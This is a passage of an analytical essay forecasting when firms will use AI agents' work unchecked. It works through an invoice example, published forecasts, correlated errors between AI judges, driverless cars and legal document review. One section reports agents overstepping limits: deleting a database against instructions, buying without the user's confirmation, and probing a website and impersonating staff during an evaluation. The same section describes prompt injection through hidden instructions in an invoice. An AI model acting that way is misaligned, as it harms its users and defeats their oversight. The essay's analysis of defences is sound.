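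Whether full checking pays depends heavily on what share of errors the checkers catch. If they catch only half, the thresholds fall to 4.6% and 1.1%. Full checking then no longer pays today at a $200 loss, and takes 17 months to pay at a $5,000 loss.

Like the earlier invoice example, the table assumes that nobody checks the clerk's work. If a second person already looks at each invoice, the expected cost of hand work at a $5,000 loss falls from $31 to about $13. The agent's error rate would then have to fall to 0.25% before it could be used without checking, which would take 30 months. Selective checking would also no longer save money immediately, because the error rate among accepted invoices would have to be below 0.25% instead of 0.5%.

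Assuming that errors keep halving may be too optimistic at low error rates. Suppose 0.5% of invoices are so unclear that the agent always gets them wrong, and only the other errors halve every six months. The agent then takes 36 months instead of 22 to reach the $5,000 threshold, but only a month longer to reach the $200 threshold. If 0.7% of invoices were that unclear, it would never reach the $5,000 threshold. The Postal Service had a similar experience with its hardest addresses.

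The forecast is also sensitive to the halving time itself.

| Error rate halves every | Months to the $200 threshold | Months to the $5,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 11 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 22 |
| 12 months | 15 | 44 |
| 30 months | 38 | 111 |

The last row comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of office work in which experienced workers rated AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. An answer failed if the worker thought a manager wouldn't accept it without edits. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models' failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On the paper's fitted curve, failures halve faster once they are rare, about every 20 months, so a 30-month halving time may be too slow for an agent that starts with an 8% failure rate.

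The study projects that models will succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at that pace, which it treats as a fast scenario. A failure rate of 3–12% would still be far too high for unchecked payments where an error costs $5,000. The study measures capability, not adoption, and it gave the models all the information they needed. An agent in a real office would also have to find the right order and supplier record.

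### Published forecasts

The invoice example needs two kinds of published forecast. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do help estimate the halving time, and forecasts of what organisations will use it for help estimate the delay and the installation cost.

In a 2024 study of deployment, Svanberg and colleagues, including researchers at MIT, examined when a firm would save money by replacing people with computer vision (software that interprets images). Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the method. The researchers identified 414 visual tasks in US jobs, asked workers how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that good, and compared this cost with the wages it would save.

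Automating 80% of the tasks was technically feasible, but the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for visual work. In one example, five bakers earning $48,000 each spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A machine that did the checking could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. If suppliers sold the same system to a whole industry at competitive prices, automation could be cheaper than workers for tasks that account for as much as 88% of that pay.

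*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by letting firms choose how accurate a system to build. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best with a mediocre system and people to handle what it can't. At the level of single firms, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for visual work, and mostly only partial automation. Li and colleagues expect that this division of work will often last, rather than be only a transition to full automation. The census and the Postal Service are reasonable precedents, since people at both still handled the hardest cases years after machines took over most of the work.

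Neither study subtracts the losses from undetected errors, because both require the finished work to be accurate enough. But both include development costs, which the invoice example has so far left out. Suppose connecting the agent to the firm's accounts costs $50,000. At a saving of $2.70 per invoice, the firm recovers this after about 18,500 invoices. That would take just over two months for a company with 100,000 invoices a year and nearly four years for one with 5,000. A small firm would probably wait until its accounting software included an agent.

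Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also forecast deployment, but from the history of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and gradually changing how people work. They expect major economic effects to take decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

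In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimates of whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old methods. One reason they give is that complex models are hard to test, as with Epic's model for predicting sepsis.

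That example also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because the model spread to hundreds of hospitals anyway. The clinical history supports the forecast for systems that act alone, such as IDx-DR, but not for software that only advises, which can spread quickly even where errors are dangerous.

Both have since updated their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a sharp break from the past, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think organisations will limit how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to verify. This agrees with the evidence on agents, which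 do best where a program can test their code or check their proofs.

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI capability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

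Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. From this they calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Extending the recent pace gives a date in 2027 for AI that replaces researchers, while extending a trend in how much engineers say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, gives a median of February 2027 when they require it to match the factor of 1.7.

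If they are right, the invoice agent's error rate could halve every three months instead of every six, and the agent would reach the $5,000 threshold in 11 months. But they don't forecast when a finance director will let an agent pay suppliers unchecked, so their forecast is compatible with slow deployment in the next few years. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what happens afterwards, when a much more capable AI might also reorganise firms and test systems.

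*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) forecasts adoption more directly, by surveying 339 experts. Their median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. This figure is little help in predicting how often people will use AI output without checking it, because assisted work could include both an accountant who reads every line of an agent's output and one who reads none of it.

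### The record of past forecasts

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973.

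He also found that later accounts exaggerate the hype. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, and people often quote this as a prediction that machines would take over all work. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He forecast capability separately from deployment, and only the capability forecast failed badly.

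Some in the field were less confident. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and 27% expected it within 20. In 1963 the mathematician Claude Shannon described machine translation as poor but perhaps good enough to give a reader the general idea, and the scientists at Oak Ridge came to use it that way.

Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from this record. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts are also about human-level AI, so they don't show how often people misjudge the adoption of a useful but unreliable tool.

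Recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast before its November revision gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now estimates. A forecaster who automatically discounted predictions of fast progress because such predictions failed in the 1960s would have done badly in the 2020s.

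Forecasts of deployment may be too optimistic even when forecasts of capability are too cautious. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions. The only one that came true was about capability, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. This isn't a fair sample, because the site picks predictions that attracted a lot of attention. The prediction about code may also have been early rather than wrong, since Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026.

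The four histories also include forecasts that were too optimistic and others that were too pessimistic. The Postal Service underestimated how long it would take to automate the hardest part of its job. John Pierce, who dismissed speech recognition in 1969, overlooked how useful it would be for simple tasks.

### Probabilities for the invoice agent

This record gives no good reason to bet everything on one halving time. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives a 20% chance to three months, 40% to six, 25% to twelve and 15% to thirty. The forecaster adds a year for installation and reorganisation after the agent reaches the threshold. There is also a 20% chance that the firm never stops checking, perhaps because its auditors object. The probabilities of unchecked use are then:

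| By the end of | $200 loss | $5,000 loss | $5,000 loss, clerk's work already checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 48% | 16% | 0% |
| 2029 | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| 2031 | 80% | 68% | 48% |

The zero appears only because the forecaster considered four halving times, none shorter than three months. A better estimate would be a few per cent. The delay could also be shorter than a year if the firm had already adopted selective checking, because the agent would be connected to the firm's accounts and the staff would be used to working with it.

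It helps to have a threshold that somebody can measure, as the invoice firm can by counting errors. The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates why. The AI Futures Project had previously relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace software engineers. But nobody knew what time horizon this would require, or whether any would be enough, so the group looked for other measures.

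After six months, the firm could test the agent on another 1,000 invoices. It should find about 20 errors if the error rate halves every three months, 40 if it halves every six months, 57 if every twelve and 70 if every thirty. Finding 40 would raise the probability of the six-month halving time from 40% to about 96%. In the case with a $5,000 loss and nobody checking the clerk, the chance of unchecked use by the end of 2029 would then rise from 48% to about 77%. Finding 70 errors instead would lower that chance to almost zero.

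If the agent's supplier agreed to cover wrong payments, as the makers of IDx-DR did for wrong diagnoses, the firm could stop checking long before the agent reached the threshold. The firm could also infer something about the supplier's own estimate of the error rate from the price of this insurance. A supplier that charged $10 per invoice to cover a $5,000 loss on each wrong payment would lose money if more than 0.2% of payments were wrong.

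## Where the comparison with agents may fail

The forecast for the invoice agent treats an AI agent as one more error-prone machine. Some objections to this comparison imply that agents will spread faster than the older machines did, and others imply that they will spread more slowly.

### Four cases chosen in hindsight

Character recognition, machine translation, speech recognition and clinical decision support all came into wide use. Abandoned technologies leave fewer records, so a sample of well-documented technologies makes adoption look more likely than it was.

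Knowing the outcomes also makes it easy to find an explanation that fits them. Suppose someone looks at ten yes-or-no features of the four technologies, and none of these features affected how soon people used the output unchecked. If each feature matches each outcome half the time by chance, it has a 1/16 chance of matching all four. The chance that at least one of the ten features matches all four is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%.

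The best reply is that the conditions for adoption come from calculating costs, and the histories serve only to test them. The calculation could have proved wrong, and in one case it partly did, because post-editing saved translators much less time than calculated. The histories also include failures, such as MYCIN and the Canadian project to translate aircraft manuals, and mammography software that spread without helping. This objection also applies less to comparisons between two uses of the same machine than to comparisons between technologies.

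This reply doesn't make the estimates of delay reliable, because they rest on only a few dates. The histories are more reliable evidence of which outputs firms will check than of how many years adoption takes.

### One agent, many tasks

A cheque reader could only read cheques, whereas a general agent connected to a firm's accounts can also handle expenses, contracts and customer emails. This spreads the cost of installation over many jobs, so agents may reach small firms and uncommon tasks for which a dedicated machine was never worth buying.

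The cost of testing is harder to share. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases, so a firm that wants this assurance for fifty kinds of task needs 15,000. Many firms will be tempted to test a few tasks and assume that the rest are similar, like a hospital that tests a translation engine in Spanish and then uses it in Armenian. METEO passed weather forecasts it couldn't analyse to a human translator, but a general agent will attempt almost anything, often with no sign that it does the task badly.

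Agents can also repair some of their own mistakes, which older machines mostly couldn't. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most agents coped well. But many of the same models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This fits METR's finding that agents struggle without clear feedback, since a broken tool usually returns an error message and a misunderstood instruction doesn't. Self-repair may therefore add least in jobs where checking takes a lot of work.

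Greater ability didn't always make agents more predictable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Agents also tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

### Falling costs

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. They estimate that the price of computing, which the older machines depended on, fell only about a sixth as fast.

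The price decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. The 13-fold estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the estimate may not hold for office work.

Even a 13-fold fall in running costs would barely change the forecast for the invoice agent, which costs only 30 cents per invoice. If it cost nothing, the highest error rate acceptable for unchecked use, at a loss of $5,000 per error, would rise from 0.614% to 0.620%. Lower running costs matter much more for tasks that take an agent hours or many attempts.

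A faster fall in error rates would make more difference. According to METR (2026), the length of task that agents complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. METR doesn't measure the trend at 99% success, but expects it to be similar because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other.

If METR is right, the two failure curves described earlier show how fast errors on a fixed, short task should fall. When failures are rare, the failure rate is approximately

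$$1 - S(t) \approx \ln 2 \left(\frac{t}{T_{50}}\right)^k$$

With a constant failure rate (*k* = 1), errors halve each time *T*<sub>50</sub> doubles, which is every 4.3 months. With *k* = 0.6, the estimate for most agents, they halve every 131/0.6 = 218 days, or about seven months. Across these two values of *k*, errors would fall three- to sevenfold a year. That is slower than the fall in costs but close to the six-month halving time in the invoice example. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the study of office work by Mertens and colleagues implied a halving time of about 30 months.

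Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress in reliability, but this doesn't show that errors are falling slowly, because they tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*s* − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. An agent could therefore make far fewer errors without improving its score. The slow progress is still a bad sign for selective checking, which depends on predictable failures.

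### Machines that check machines

A firm could spend the savings on more machine checks. If prices fall 13-fold by next year, it can then run 13 checks for the price of one today. The extra checks are less useful if the checkers miss the same errors.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss a share *r* of the errors in an agent's work. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

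$$r^2 + \rho\, r(1-r)$$

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 0.25% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 2.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 5% |

When one checker misses 5% of errors, adding a second with the same miss rate cuts the share missed by a factor of 20 if their misses are independent, but by less than half if their misses have a correlation of 0.56.

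The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), who had AI models judge which of two responses was better and compared the judgements with trusted labels. Among ten judges built on five small open models, errors had an average correlation of 0.21. For three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

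Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and the three frontier models provide as much as 1.4. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 4.8 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The formula measures the statistical evidence in the votes, not how often the majority will be right. Mixing five open models with six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

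Mistakes in the labels may account for part of the frontier models' correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as making the same error. If 3% of labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of pairs, the judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random made little difference, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly mattered.

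Other studies find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The two kinds tended to err on the same cases, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little.

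A second model is therefore worth having, but a firm can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many errors will get past both checkers. It has to plant errors and count how many do. Running code, verifying a formal proof or matching a payment to an order is more promising, because these checks work differently from a language model. They may miss errors too, but there is less reason to expect them to miss the same ones.

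### Actions, attacks and new kinds of failure

A postal computer could misread a badly written address, but the address couldn't give it new instructions. An AI agent reads instructions and data in the same form, so a fraudster can hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. This is called *prompt injection*. A low error rate on a random sample of ordinary invoices doesn't show that an agent is safe from it, because an attacker can search for an input that works and then send it to every firm that uses the same agent.

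Even very rare attacks can change whether a firm should stop checking an agent's work. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 led to a successful attack that cost the firm $1 million, an expected loss of $10 per invoice. Where an ordinary error costs $200, hand work costs $7 per invoice, including the cost of the clerk's errors. Unchecked use would then no longer pay, even if the agent made no ordinary errors. Where an ordinary error costs $5,000, unchecked use could still pay, but the threshold for the agent's ordinary error rate would fall from 0.61% to 0.41%. A test on 600 invoices would have only a 0.6% chance of including such an attack.

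Agents also cause harm when no one is attacking them. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, agents in an outside organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they didn't reach any private data. An error rate for the assigned task doesn't measure behaviour like this, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way.

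Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke the rules of a simulated customer service job much less often than older ones, and that most violations were minor. That is encouraging, but they didn't test deliberate attacks. Firms can limit the damage from such attacks by restricting what an agent may do. If the invoice agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and a person has to approve changes to the list, a hidden instruction can't make the agent pay a stranger.

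The histories are still a reasonable guide for an agent with such narrow permissions. But an agent that can read outside email, change records and send money has no close precedent among the four technologies. Firms will probably keep checking its actions for longer than they would based on its error rate alone.

Two technologies outside the original four offer a further test, but they are weaker evidence than a real forecast because anyone who applies the method to them now already knows what happened.

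### Driverless cars

Driving is precision-critical, and a person who watches the road all the time saves no labour by letting the car drive. In the earlier terms, *v* is about as large as *h*. The method would therefore have predicted that companies would use safety drivers for testing but not as a permanent check, and that a driverless taxi service could not start until cars were about as safe as human drivers.

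In 2007 several driverless vehicles completed a race that DARPA, a US military research agency, held on mock city streets. Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the race. By July 2026 it was operating in more than ten cities.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

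| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The human figures exclude motorways, and Waymo adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

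The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, ranging from 76% in Phoenix to none in Austin, where the sample was small. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so these results don't show how they would do elsewhere.

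Waymo largely set its own standard. It says that its cars undergo a formal safety review before deployment, using acceptance criteria it has published. US regulators collect crash reports but did not require Waymo to achieve a particular crash rate before it opened the service in 2020. Driverless miles could not have proved much by then either. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a car must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is safer than a human driver. A 2024 comparison by Waymo's researchers still covered only 7.1 million miles.

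The method gets the main features right. Waymo first removed the driver in a limited area, much as Canada's weather service started with a limited language, and its cars have proved safer than human drivers. Cars that need constant supervision reached ordinary buyers, but as a convenience. IIHS warns that their drivers get tired of watching and trust the system too much, as other human checkers do.

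The break-even calculation would have been too lenient, though. Suppose that removing the driver saves 50 cents a mile after the cost of equipment, and a serious crash costs $5 million. Unchecked use would then pay at up to 0.31 serious crashes per million miles, about one and a half times the human rate. Waymo's rate is far lower. One reason may be that a crash can cost the company much more than it costs the victims. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the service.

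In 2007, the method couldn't have given a useful date for a driverless service, because nobody knew how fast crash rates would fall. A forecaster who assumed the service would take ten years to arrive, the time mammography software took to spread, would have expected it too early.

### Computer-assisted review of legal documents

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. In computer-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these labels to classify the rest. *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of relevant documents that the search finds.

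Lawyers had treated human review as the standard without measuring its accuracy. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search system on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers using it thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared people who read every document with two of the best computer-assisted methods. On average, the people found 59% of the relevant documents and the computer-assisted methods found 77%. Cormack had worked on one of those methods, and typical products may have done worse.

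In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with about three million emails. He reasoned that the rules require a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, not a perfect one, and that reading everything by hand was expensive and not especially accurate. Under the agreed procedure, lawyers would check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected.

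Such a sample gives an estimate of recall without anyone reading the rest. Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and lawyers read them all and find that 80,000 are relevant. They then read 2,399 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find that 48, or 2%, are relevant. The software has therefore missed about 18,000 relevant documents, and recall is 80,000/98,000, or 82%. Allowing for sampling error, recall is probably between 78% and 86%.

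Courts didn't set a single required level of recall. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, also in 2012, a Virginia judge let the defendants use computer-assisted review after they proposed a target of 75% recall. Under the 2018 review procedure in a price-fixing case against US chicken producers, recall of 70–80% was consistent with an adequate review but not enough to prove that the review was adequate. Peck had written in 2015 that it was by then settled law that courts would let a party use computer-assisted review if it wanted to.

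The method would have predicted that people would let the software reject documents unchecked as soon as it missed no more than they did, since it was much cheaper. It would also have predicted that people would keep checking documents before releasing them, because accidentally releasing a confidential lawyer-client letter can do far more harm than missing one more routine email. Both predictions were broadly right. Since 2008, US courts have been able to order that an accidental disclosure doesn't give up the right to confidentiality, which makes such errors less harmful.

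The predicted date would have been too early unless the forecaster allowed for legal approval. A lawyer who used the software before 2012 risked having a judge reject the search and order a new one. Approval didn't persuade everyone to use it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the city wanted to search by keyword instead. Judge Peck thought computer-assisted review would be the better method, but he refused to make the city use it.
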